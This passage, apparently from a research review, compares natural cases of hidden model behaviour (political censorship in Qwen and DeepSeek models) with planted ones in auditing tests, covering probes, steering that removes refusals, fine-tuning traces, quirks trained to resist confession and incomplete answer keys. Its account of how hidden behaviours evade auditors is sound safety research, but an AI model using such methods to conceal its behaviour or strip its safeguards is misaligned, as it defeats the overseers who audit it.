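One possible explanation is that any further training weakens the censorship. Another is that a Western model wrote Alpaca's answers, and the Qwen models learned its habits along with its style. To test which is right, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 write new answers to the same Alpaca questions and trained on those instead. This training did not improve honesty, as it should have if any further training were enough, so the result favors the second explanation. However, these comparisons used only the 10 tuning questions, so a few unusual answers could change the results.

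The first explanation cannot account for why examples in context worked, because that technique involves no training. Here too, filling the conversation with random chat answers produced much of the same improvement as filling it with truthful answers to factual questions. The researchers suggest that the censorship training may mainly affect short conversations, with its effect weakening as a conversation gets longer.

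These controls show that a technique can score well on this test by disrupting the censorship, without making the model more honest in general. Such a technique might fail on a model whose concealment survives long conversations. Anyone who uses the test to compare honesty techniques should also run each technique with ordinary data and credit only the difference. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on honesty data still outperformed fine-tuning it on ordinary data from Alpaca.

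The researchers also checked whether the models might have learned the missing facts from training data written by a Western model. This is unlikely, because honesty data written by the Qwen models themselves generally worked better than data written by Claude.

### Telling false answers from true ones

For lie detection, Casademunt and colleagues used the answers that the two Qwen3 models gave without any elicitation. They labeled an answer truthful if its honesty score was above 50, it mentioned more than half of the listed facts, and it contradicted none. They labeled it untruthful if it scored 50 or below and mentioned no more than half of the facts. They left out answers that fit neither description, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

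The simplest detector is the censored model itself. In one version, the researchers showed it the question and answer as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answer was accurate. In the other, they asked it in the same conversation whether it had just said anything inaccurate.

They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, on 306 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same true statement, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. None of the pairs involved Chinese politics.

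| Detector | Qwen3-32B: false answers caught | Qwen3-32B: true answers wrongly flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers caught | Qwen3-VL-8B: true answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Same model, judging the answer as another's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Same model, asked to confess | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |

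Qwen3-32B judged its own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did when they were presented as coming from another source. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and with Qwen3-VL-8B it was worse than guessing, because the model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B's true answers are rough, since they are consistent with a sample of only about 31, in which each answer moves the percentage by about three points.

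The probe's results on Qwen3-32B are less impressive than its catch rate suggests. The researchers chose its threshold so that it would flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, yet it flagged 43.0% of true answers about the censored topics. It may have been reacting partly to the subject, or to the model's cautious wording about it.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reused the 90 questions on newer models, Kimi K3 and several sizes of Qwen3.5, and its probes did much better. The researchers trained them on far more data, about 153,000 conversations, mostly with falsehoods that a reader could recognize from the conversation itself or from common knowledge. The AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one, was at least 98% for all four probe designs on every model except the smallest.

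Part of this improvement comes from an easier test. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how confident it was that each answer contained a falsehood, and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10. They also assume that an overseer with access only to Chinese models could not catch these falsehoods by reading the text, because those models would not flag them. But Qwen3-32B caught four out of five of its own false answers, which counts against that assumption.

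### Which Chinese models are censored?

A model's country of origin does not determine whether it can serve as a target. Casademunt and colleagues observed censorship in the Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families, while GLM, MiMo and Kimi models had high honesty scores on the same questions, although Kimi still showed some signs of censorship. The researchers suggest that Kimi's censorship may be milder or concern other topics. Their questions could easily miss censorship on other topics because they chose ones that Qwen3-32B had answered falsely.

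The newer Kimi K3 does give some clearly false answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues sampled each model, including Kimi K3, until they had at least 100 answers that their judge rated above 90. Larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer politically motivated falsehoods than smaller ones, so a tester using a large recent model may need to collect many answers to get enough false ones.

Casademunt and colleagues also considered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Llama to imitate R1. It produced far fewer falsehoods than R1, possibly because Llama was never censored, so they dropped it. But CrowdStrike found that the same model's bias in writing code was similar to R1's and often stronger. This kind of training can pass on one behavior while mostly losing a related one, so testers have to measure each behavior again in each version.

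Small samples can also make a model look censored when it isn't. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) screened 46 models by comparing how often they censored questions about China with how often they censored matching questions about Western events. Kimi-K2's gap was 88 percentage points with 8 questions of each kind, but only 9 points with 32. Qwen3-8B's gap was 74 points in the larger screen, so it remains a suitable target.

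Censorship can also depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 of Frank's English questions accurately and in detail, but it refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong when they were asked in Chinese. Casademunt and colleagues wrote their questions in English, so the GLM family's high scores may not carry over to Chinese.

### Where the censorship sits

The Qwen3 models censor their answers even when researchers run the downloaded weights on their own computers, without a company filter. The censorship must therefore come from the weights. A company can also censor a chatbot with a separate filter that blocks certain questions or deletes answers, but an auditor could not learn about such a filter by studying the weights.

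Frank tried to locate it more precisely. He recorded each model's activations on 24 politically sensitive questions and 24 matched controls, and took the difference between the two averages as a "political" direction. He then changed the activations as the model answered, using the formula

*h′* = *h* − *α*(*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *h* is the model's activation, *v* is the political direction scaled to length 1, and *h* · *v* measures how much of that direction the activation contains. Setting *α* to 1 removes the direction exactly, and larger values reverse it.

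This intervention eliminated refusals in every model he tried, while changing unrelated directions, such as formality, had little effect, so the political direction is part of what causes the refusals. The evidence that accurate answers replaced the refusals is weaker. In GLM-4-9B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which he included as a Western control, human raters judged 15 of 32 answers (46.9%) accurate before the intervention and 17 of 32 (53.1%) after it.

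In Qwen3-8B, the intervention produced almost no accurate answers. The model often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model stores its knowledge of the events together with the signal that they are sensitive. But he used values of *α* from 2 to 20, all of which reverse the direction, and the highest made the model's text less coherent. The strength of the intervention may therefore have caused some of the errors. Changing a direction linked to safety refusals at the same strengths produced no wrong events, which supports Frank's reading to some extent.

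Frank also found that refusals are becoming a poor measure of censorship in small Qwen models. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused 25%, while Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, released ten months later, refused none outright. Yet a judge model gave the newer models' answers the maximum score for following the Chinese government's account. An agent that counted refusals would report that the censorship had gone. The judge's scores may be unreliable, since a human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 "evasive" labels it gave in a related task. The trend also doesn't hold across the Qwen family, since the much larger Qwen3.5-397B still refused 19.0% of the time in Casademunt and colleagues' English test.

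The censorship may also consist of several behaviors that depend on the topic. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a follow-up to Frank's study, reduced refusals of Tiananmen questions from 100% to 0% by shifting activations along a political direction. Before the shift, the model refused all 8 Tiananmen questions but only 1 of the other 112 sensitive questions, according to an automated count that missed some refusals. Similarly, in Frank's tests of Qwen3-8B, a direction derived from Tiananmen questions alone eliminated refusals of those questions, while one derived from eight topics together lowered refusals across them by only about 5 percentage points. An auditor who disables the censorship of one topic should therefore test the others separately.

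## Are natural cases more realistic than planted ones?

Natural cases are more realistic in how the behavior arose, but planted cases can better imitate a model that hides its behavior from auditors. Critics usually object that narrow fine-tuning makes a planted behavior unusually easy to find, so a method that succeeds on planted cases may fail on a deployed model. Experiments support this objection for some common ways of planting a behavior, but they also show that testers can plant behaviors that are much harder to find. The evidence that natural behaviors are harder to find is mostly indirect.

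### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned only on 40,000 documents about baking cakes can improve its predictions by always favoring baking-related text, even before it has read anything. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that models do learn such a constant bias, and that it reveals the topic of the training data.

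Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. They run both models on 10,000 random passages and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each passage.
2. For each of the five positions, they calculate *δ* = *h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original) and average it over all the passages. The passages have no common subject, so the average mainly reflects what fine-tuning changed regardless of the text.
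3. They insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model name the words it corresponds to. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to its activations as it writes.

At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the model. Steering also revealed the subject. When steered, a model trained on false facts about cakes answered an unrelated request with instructions for baking one.

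Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent running on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 planted models. A judge graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5, and a 2 usually required only the broad subject. With five prompts to try on the models, the agent earned at least a 2 on 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat but had 50 prompts. For more detailed answers, graded at least 4, the figures were 30% and 1%. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, so the totals mostly reflect that way of planting.

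Minder and colleagues found almost no such traces from broad chat training, and the traces in models adapted to a specialist field were weaker than those in the planted models. They also compared some planted models with base models from before post-training, so the differences reflected both broad and narrow training. The narrow subject still stood out, and the agent did about as well as before. A behavior learned in post-training along with thousands of other things would presumably leave a much fainter trace. These results are good evidence about training in general, but the researchers did not test the method on a documented natural behavior such as censorship.

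They also tested whether the lean is a form of overfitting, meaning it helps only with the training data. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along *δ* with the same part of the original model's activations. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, and the result for the third was inconclusive.

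### Planting the same quirk in different ways

If the trace comes from the training method, a different method should be able to plant the same behavior less conspicuously. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 small models based on OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

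Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model. The researchers trained it on transcripts, on synthetic documents, or by direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They did each of these three ways with and without unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, is closer to how a model might acquire a quirk by accident. OLMo's post-training data are public, so the researchers changed some of the original preference data to fit the quirk and repeated that stage of training.

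A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, however it was trained. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until nearly all models with the same quirk showed it at a rate within about six percentage points of the integrated version's. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the rates in AuditBench, where the training method also made a large difference. Averaged across tools, their agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on transcript-trained models with the stronger training. Some of that gap may come from differences in how often the models showed their quirks.

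Large differences remained with the rates matched. The integrated version was generally the hardest or second hardest to read with steering and with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. This held across quirks and base models. The logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely next words, was an exception for the Italian food quirk.

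Integrated training scatters the quirk's examples through a large and varied dataset. A constant bias toward submarines would not help a model predict the rest of that data, so training is less likely to produce one. Szablewski and colleagues expect that quirks introduced even earlier in training would be even harder to detect, because the signal would mix with more of what the model learns. This fits the overfitting explanation, but their experiment does not isolate overfitting as the cause. They also tested replacing the submarine data with newly generated data while keeping the quirk's frequency the same. The quirk was generally harder to detect in the resulting models, so the source of the data matters as well as where it enters training.

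They also made 96 distilled models by training a clean model from one family on transcripts written by a quirky "teacher" model from the other. The oracle's investigator identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained ones. The figure was 5.6% when the teacher had learned its quirk by DPO. The researchers suggest that a distilled model learns from its teacher's ordinary prose and so avoids the odd style of purpose-made training data. Distillation is still narrow fine-tuning, so even a planted behavior can be hard to identify.

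Few of the other patterns were consistent. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk. All the models had about a billion parameters, and the methods might rank differently on larger models with more serious behaviors.

The tools also generally worked best when they could compare a quirky model with a version that lacked the quirk. Natural cases rarely have such a version. Qwen3 has a base version, for example, but it lacks all of the chat version's post-training, not just the censorship.

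### Does adding unrelated data help?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning. In their tests, adding even 4,000 passages of web text to 40,000 synthetic documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2 on the five-point scale. However, the added text also weakened the false beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B. Weaker behaviors are harder to find, so the low scores may only partly reflect greater realism.

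When Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk's frequency constant, the benefit was unreliable. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two and easier in two, and it made almost no difference in the other four.

Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show three demographic biases when answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. In all six comparisons, adding chat data made the model's reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning appeared as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

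These models also had almost no readable trace in their activations before the chat data were added, so the added data had nothing to fix. The researchers had trained the models only to choose an answer, which may explain why the models did not develop the bias toward a subject that training on long documents about it produces. A tester should look for a trace before adding data, and check afterwards that the data did not introduce a new trace.

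### Damage to the rest of the model

Narrow fine-tuning can also change behavior that the testers did not mean to change. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported tests of several sets of models with planted behaviors, including AuditBench's. Most of the models still did well on a general-knowledge test, but they followed instructions less reliably and their preferences became less consistent.

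The most serious problem for an audit was that some models repeated their training data. The researchers studied the smaller Qwen3-14B versions of AuditBench's document-trained models. They didn't tell the models that they were PRISM-4, but 15.2% of 18,584 completions still mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 completions with such mentions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behavior as a documented fact. That is roughly 3% of all completions, so an agent that collected a few hundred could expect to find the answer by accident.

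In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, a team of independent researchers described a way to find such leaks systematically. They have the planted model write many completions, then rank them by how much more probable each one is under the planted model than under an unmodified reference model. Across many public planted models, a completion that revealed the behavior was often among the top 10 or 100. An auditor with this tool detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviors on average, versus 58.0% with the best tool in the original study. The team worries that testers will overrate tools like theirs, because a future deceptive model would not leak in this way.

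Other replies disputed how damaged the models were. Arcadia Alignment had found that one Qwen3 model's rate of correctly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. One of AuditBench's developers explained that they had trained the Qwen3 models without reasoning and in a new chat format, and that their main results came from the Llama models. Another commenter said that the drop in general knowledge was very small and that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. These objections weaken the claim of general damage but do not explain the leaks.

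In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed that testers check a planted model against its original in three respects:

- **Behavior:** it shows the planted behavior when the trigger is present, and rarely does so when the testers remove only the trigger.
- **Capability:** it keeps the original's general knowledge, specialist knowledge and quality of conversation.
- **Naturalness:** a judge cannot tell its reasoning from the original's, and its activations do not reveal the subject of the fine-tuning.

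They reviewed 11 earlier studies and found that all had measured how often the behavior appeared, but none had covered everything on this list. Their own recipe is to train by DPO and then average the new weights with the original ones:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *qW*(trained)

The model keeps all of its new training when *q* is 1 and none of it when *q* is 0. In the published example, a model with *q* = 0.8 showed its bias about as often as the fully trained one, but at 0.6 the bias fell below the required rate.

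A planted behavior can be harder to find in a damaged model. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on the less damaged ones, and its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' general knowledge. Two of the models each showed the cake quirk about 71% of the time, but one had deteriorated so much that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens revealed the quirk more often in the healthy model.

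Medical models with the racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while those with the gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, which other features of the training could explain. Even so, testers cannot assume that planted models are all too easy to audit by the same amount.

### Which methods work on planted and natural cases?

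User prefill (completing the user's turn) and sparse autoencoders had helped auditors on planted models but did poorly on censored Qwen3 models. The table compares these methods with two others, using results from AuditBench and the censorship test. The AuditBench figures are the share of runs in which the agent found the planted behavior, and the Qwen3 figures are the share of listed facts revealed in ten answers.

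| Method | AuditBench: behavior found | Qwen3-32B: facts revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% | 68.8% |
| Completing the user's turn | 53.2% with a helper model, about 35% without | 53.6% |
| Plain-text completion | 58.0% with a helper model, about 35% without | 85.1% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Little benefit overall | No clear benefit |

The two tests of completing the user's turn measure different things, so the contrast between their results is less clear than it looks. An AuditBench agent has to discover the hidden behavior, while the censorship test names the sensitive subject in advance and counts facts. In the models with Contextual Optimism, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. With this tool, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another,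 although it rarely found it through ordinary chat. An invented user message may reveal what a model has learned to watch for, but it is not a natural place for a list of facts. A fairer test would let Qwen3 invent users without giving it a subject, and count how often those users asked about censored subjects.

Results also depend on the particular model. Casademunt and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking usually stopped after a few words when it had to continue the user's message, which would limit this method whether the behavior was natural or planted. The method also gave AuditBench's agent no advantage until a helper model supplied many varied openings.

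Sparse autoencoders provide even weaker evidence of a difference between planted and natural cases. They helped the human teams in Anthropic's original auditing game, and in one group of AuditBench models they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit overall, so the tool is not reliably useful on planted models. With Qwen3, Casademunt and colleagues found a few features that seemed informative, but most reflected the words in the text. The researchers had also kept terms related to China out of the feature labels so that the autoencoder would not serve as a search tool for sensitive text. This made the test stricter than it might have been on a planted model.

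Steering toward honesty produced the opposite pattern, helping on Qwen3 and hurting on AuditBench. Steered AuditBench models often generated confessions to misbehavior that nobody had planted, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The censorship test avoids this problem by using a fixed list of facts, but an agent asking Qwen3 open-ended questions about its hidden behavior might run into it.

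The comparison shows that success on one planted suite poorly predicts success on censorship. Naturalness may not be the reason, because the tests also differ in task, model, scoring and how the researchers built each tool. A cleaner experiment would train an uncensored model to give the same false answers as Qwen3, at the same rate, and use the same methods on both models.

### How realistic is censorship as a test?

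Censorship is easier to uncover than the hardest planted behaviors. Plain-text completion alone got most of the listed facts out of DeepSeek-R1. On AuditBench's transcript-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the agent's success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above ordinary chat, and 9 of the 12 tools lowered it. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training may be relatively weak. They also consider a more hopeful possibility for auditors, that even the most capable models remain vulnerable to simple methods, which might therefore work on future models too.

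The Chinese developers also had a different purpose from AuditBench's testers. They presumably wanted their models to give acceptable answers to ordinary users, and may have trained them to keep refusing when users pressed. That training would not teach a model to hide the policy's existence from an investigator. During plain-text completion, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 produced examples of censored answers without being asked, which a model trained to hide its policy would probably not do.

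A deliberate policy may also resemble a planted behavior more than a goal that emerged unnoticed. A developer who censors a model chooses the subjects and the acceptable replies, then trains the model to connect them, much as a tester who plants a behavior does with a trigger and a reaction. If the developer spread the censorship examples through a large post-training dataset, the two cases may differ mainly in scale and timing, but outsiders cannot check whether the developer did this. If the developer instead added the examples in a separate final stage, the censored model could have the same kind of trace as a model with a planted behavior. Researchers could look for that trace by applying the method of Minder and colleagues to the base and chat versions of Qwen3.

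The censorship can also be simple internally, since Frank could switch off refusals with a single political direction. He needed a set of political questions to find it, so an auditor who did not already suspect censorship would have a harder job. But his result is a reason not to assume that natural behaviors are always spread thinly through a model.

There is also some evidence that work on planted models can be useful in auditing real ones. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who released a copy of the model from Anthropic's original auditing game, report that methods developed during the game informed later audits of production models, though they give no figures for how much the methods helped.

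### Four kinds of realism

Arcadia Alignment distinguishes how plausibly a behavior arises, how normally the rest of the model behaves, and how severe the behavior is. For comparing natural and planted cases, it is useful to ask four questions:

- **Origin:** Could the behavior have arisen in the same way during a company's own training?
- **Internal form:** Does the model represent the behavior as it would if it had learned it in ordinary training?
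- **Concealment:** Does the model resist discovery as a deceptive model might?
- **Severity:** Is the behavior as strong and as harmful as the ones auditors fear?

| Kind of realism | Planted cases | Natural cases |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Usually low; higher when testers put the behavior into the original post-training data | High, but censorship represents only deliberate policies |
| Internal form | Low for many document-trained models; varies widely with the method | Probably high, but largely untested |
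| Concealment | Medium to high when testers train against confession | Low in the best-documented cases |
| Severity | Adjustable, although many experiments use harmless quirks | Varies; no documented case clearly involves a hidden long-term goal |

Natural cases also differ in origin. Gemma's distress-like language is a better model of an accident than censorship is, since Google presumably did not want Gemma to express despair over number puzzles. But the behavior is not hidden, so it tests whether an agent tries the right kind of conversation, not whether the agent can overcome concealment.

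Natural cases are probably more realistic in how the behavior is represented inside the model, because they come from the kind of training that auditors want to study. But this advantage is limited to the kind of training a particular model received. A behavior that one company added in a short final stage may look different inside the model from one that emerged over months of reinforcement learning. Planted cases also vary widely, from models whose activations reveal the subject to distilled models that the activation oracle can hardly read.

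Planted cases have a clearer advantage in concealment, although their concealment is artificial too. AuditBench's models learned from examples what not to admit. They may not have any aim that would lead them to hide a behavior in situations the examples did not cover. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

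How severe a test case should be depends on the purpose of the test. Arcadia Alignment suggests using severe planted models to test whether a safeguard holds up in something close to the worst case, and more natural ones to learn how a behavior arises. A tester can make a planted behavior stronger or more dangerous, but has to use a natural one as it occurs, whether it is common, like Gemma's distress, or rare, like Qwen3.8's upload attempt.

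Natural cases tend to be poorly concealed, partly because a behavior enters the collection only after somebody has noticed it. The collection therefore lacks any behavior of a released model that is hidden well enough to escape notice, and those are the behaviors for which auditors most need a realistic test.

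## How reliable is the answer key for a behavior nobody planted?

An answer key can include claims about behavior, cause and completeness. For Qwen3-32B, these might be that the model gives false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, that it does so because its developer trained it to follow the Chinese government's account, and that it has no other behavior an auditor should report. When nobody planted the behavior, the evidence usually supports the first claim, sometimes the second, and never the third.

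A grader needs only the claim about behavior to credit an agent for reporting the censorship, but needs a claim about cause to credit an explanation. A grader who marks the agent's other reports as false because they are not on the key assumes that the key is complete. Even the nearly complete lists of glitch tokens cover only one kind of behavior.

### Measuring and intervening

Most answer keys for natural cases come from prompting the model many times and counting how often the behavior appears. The resulting count is good evidence about behavior if the sample is large and includes a control. It can mislead if the sample is small, as with Kimi-K2's apparent censorship, or if the judge model makes mistakes.

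A measurement of one model may also not apply to a closely related one. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13%. It may censor other prompts that R1 answers, but an answer key written for R1 would still be wrong for V3.

Researchers can test what causes a behavior by changing something inside the model and seeing whether the behavior changes. Frank, for example, removed a political direction from models' activations, and the models stopped refusing. Such an experiment identifies part of the computation that produces the behavior, but not which training examples put it there or whether the developer intended the result.

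Further training, another kind of intervention, can help confirm that a model has a rare behavior. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on examples of a suspected behavior but let only a small share of the trainable parameters change. They expect a model that already tends toward the behavior to learn it under tighter limits than one that doesn't.

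Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running. In a test with only 5% of its parameters free to change, the model reached 64% of the fabrication score it reached with all of them free. For two comparison behaviors, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%.

The evidence that Qwen lacks the comparison behaviors is weaker than the evidence that it fabricates. An earlier automated search by the research group Transluce found prompts that trigger the fabrication and none that trigger either comparison behavior, but it may have missed some. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how often their method gives false alarms or misses a behavior.

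### A crawler for refused topics

If a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can look up what it taught the model. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, used such data to check a method for listing every topic that a model refuses to discuss. Their program works like a web crawler, which follows links from one page to the next:

1. It asks the model about a seed term, at first just "a sensitive topic", and prefills the reply with the beginning of a list of topics to avoid. The model continues the list, and the crawler keeps the first ten terms.
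2. It translates Chinese terms into English and discards any that are too similar in meaning to terms it already has.
3. It has the model write six requests for help with each new term, then sends it those requests. A term counts as refused if the model declines to write or answer at least half of them.
4. It picks a refused term at random as the next seed and repeats the process.

Another model then groups the refused terms into topics. The separate refusal test is essential because a model that appears to have started listing forbidden topics will usually continue the list, whether or not it actually refuses those topics.

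Rager and colleagues first ran the crawler on Tülu 3 8B, whose public safety-training data cover 36 topics. With a limit of 1,000 prompts, it found 30 of them according to the paper's detailed results, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking Tülu directly what it refuses found 28, with fewer prompts. The six topics that both methods missed are mostly kinds of request, such as sharing a dream or asking for a recommendation. An earlier refusal test, which put each term into a fixed question, had missed refusals of this kind because the terms look harmless on their own.

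Training data show what the developers tried to teach, which may differ from what the model learned. If Tülu answers people who share their dreams, the crawler was right to leave that topic out, but the comparison still counts the omission as a miss. Tülu may also refuse topics that no training example covered, and the comparison gave the crawler no credit for finding those. Even fully public training data therefore don't provide a complete list of what a model refuses.

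The researchers then crawled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for which no such list exists. The crawler found refusals to discuss Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system that direct questions had not revealed. It found no comparable set in Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek started from, so DeepSeek's training is the likely source. Rager and colleagues caution that their method can't distinguish refusals that developers intended from those the model generalized from other training.

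The crawler's success rate on Tülu is weak evidence of how much it missed in DeepSeek's model. Direct questions did almost as well as the crawler on Tülu but failed to find the political refusals in DeepSeek's model, so the two models evidently differ in how easily direct questions reveal what they refuse. The raw list from DeepSeek's model also contains entries such as "None" and a stock apology, which someone has to sort out before using the list as an answer key.

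Rager and colleagues also tested whether empty reasoning causes refusals. DeepSeek's model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a set of 300 responses, half of them refusals, the reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals. But only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. The others included brief answers to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the Chinese government's line. When the researchers forced the reasoning to be empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three. Empty reasoning is therefore a weak sign of a refusal and rarely enough to cause one.

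The results suggest some causal effect, because forcing empty reasoning multiplied the gap between the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word by about 3.4. However, the ratio would also be above 1 if the model favored "Okay" in both conditions and empty reasoning made it favor "Okay" more, so the count of actual refusals is easier to interpret.

### Developers' accounts and legal requirements

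A developer's account of its model can be wrong about the version people use, even though the developer knows more about the model than outsiders do. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's 70B model to remove its censorship and found none in its own tests. Rager and colleagues found that a copy stored at 8-bit precision, which saves memory by rounding the weights, refused 10 groups of sensitive topics, while the full-precision model refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving the 8-bit one. The company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. An answer key should therefore identify the exact file it describes, including the precision of the weights.

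Chinese regulation might seem to offer a ready-made key for censorship. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires providers to test their models on two sets of questions:

- **Questions to refuse:** at least 500, covering 17 risks such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the image of the state and promoting ethnic discrimination. The model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample.
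- **Questions to answer:** at least 500, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 5% of a random sample.

A model that refused every question about Chinese history would therefore fail. The standard lists categories of risk without naming events such as the Tiananmen protests. Providers write their own questions and are supposed to update them monthly, so an outsider cannot tell from the standard which topics a given model censors. The standard also applies to services offered to the public within China and requires providers to screen users' messages with keywords and classifiers, so some of the censorship may happen outside the weights that people download.

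The standard's rules may encourage false answers, though they don't require them. A provider must keep refusals of ordinary history questions low and keep at least 90% of sampled output free of the listed risks, which include harming the state's image. Repeating the official account would satisfy both rules. This could explain Frank's finding that newer small Qwen models refused less but still followed the government's line, although nobody has shown that the standard caused the change.

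A national standard based on this document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025, with the same list of risks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it. These companies certainly know the rules, which makes deliberate censorship more plausible, but their participation doesn't show what they put in any model's training data.

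### Facts taken from another model

The answer key for the censorship test by Casademunt and colleagues uses facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers, so its accuracy depends on the models used to build it. Gemini 3 Flash rated its confidence that each fact was correct, using a prompt that included the question and the fact but no historical documents. The two Western models probably learned from much of the same text and may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent historical sources.

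The published examples have other problems. A censored model could state the listed fact that Li Hongzhi founded Falun Gong while still condemning the movement. Another listed fact is that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident at a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion. That is a judgment about public opinion, so a model that disputes it isn't necessarily lying.

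Facts can also overlap. For a question about why Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008, five of the six published examples concern Charter 08, the manifesto he helped write, so an answer that left out the manifesto would miss all five. A true detail that GPT-4.1-mini rarely mentions receives no credit.

GPT-4.1-mini contradicts a listed fact in 3.9% of its own answers. Those contradictions could come from errors in the answers, the list or the judge's grading, so small differences between models near that rate mean little.

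These flaws matter less when researchers compare techniques on one model, because every technique is scored against the same list. The comparison still favors long answers, which have more chances to mention a listed fact. Casademunt and colleagues note that plain-text completion, one of their best techniques, produces notably longer text than the other kinds of prefilling.

### What an incomplete key would teach an agent

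Suppose an agent reports ten behaviors of a released model. Four are on the answer key, three are real but undocumented, and three are mistakes. Its measured precision, the share of its reports that the key confirms, is 40%, but its true precision is 70%.

In a test, this makes the agent look worse than it is, and in training it would also change what the agent learns. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each report that matches the key and loses 1 point for every other report. The table compares this rule with one where the grader checks unlisted reports on the target model and gives credit for the real ones.

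| What the agent reports | Score using the key alone | Score if the grader checks unlisted reports |
|---|---|---|
| All ten behaviors | 4 − 6 = −2 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| The seven real ones | 4 − 3 = 1 | 7 |
| The four on the key | 4 | 4 |

Under the key alone, the agent gains as much by withholding a real discovery as by withholding a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected behavior is real, and *k* the probability that a real behavior is on the key. The expected reward for reporting it is

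*pk* − (1 − *pk*) = 2*pk* − 1

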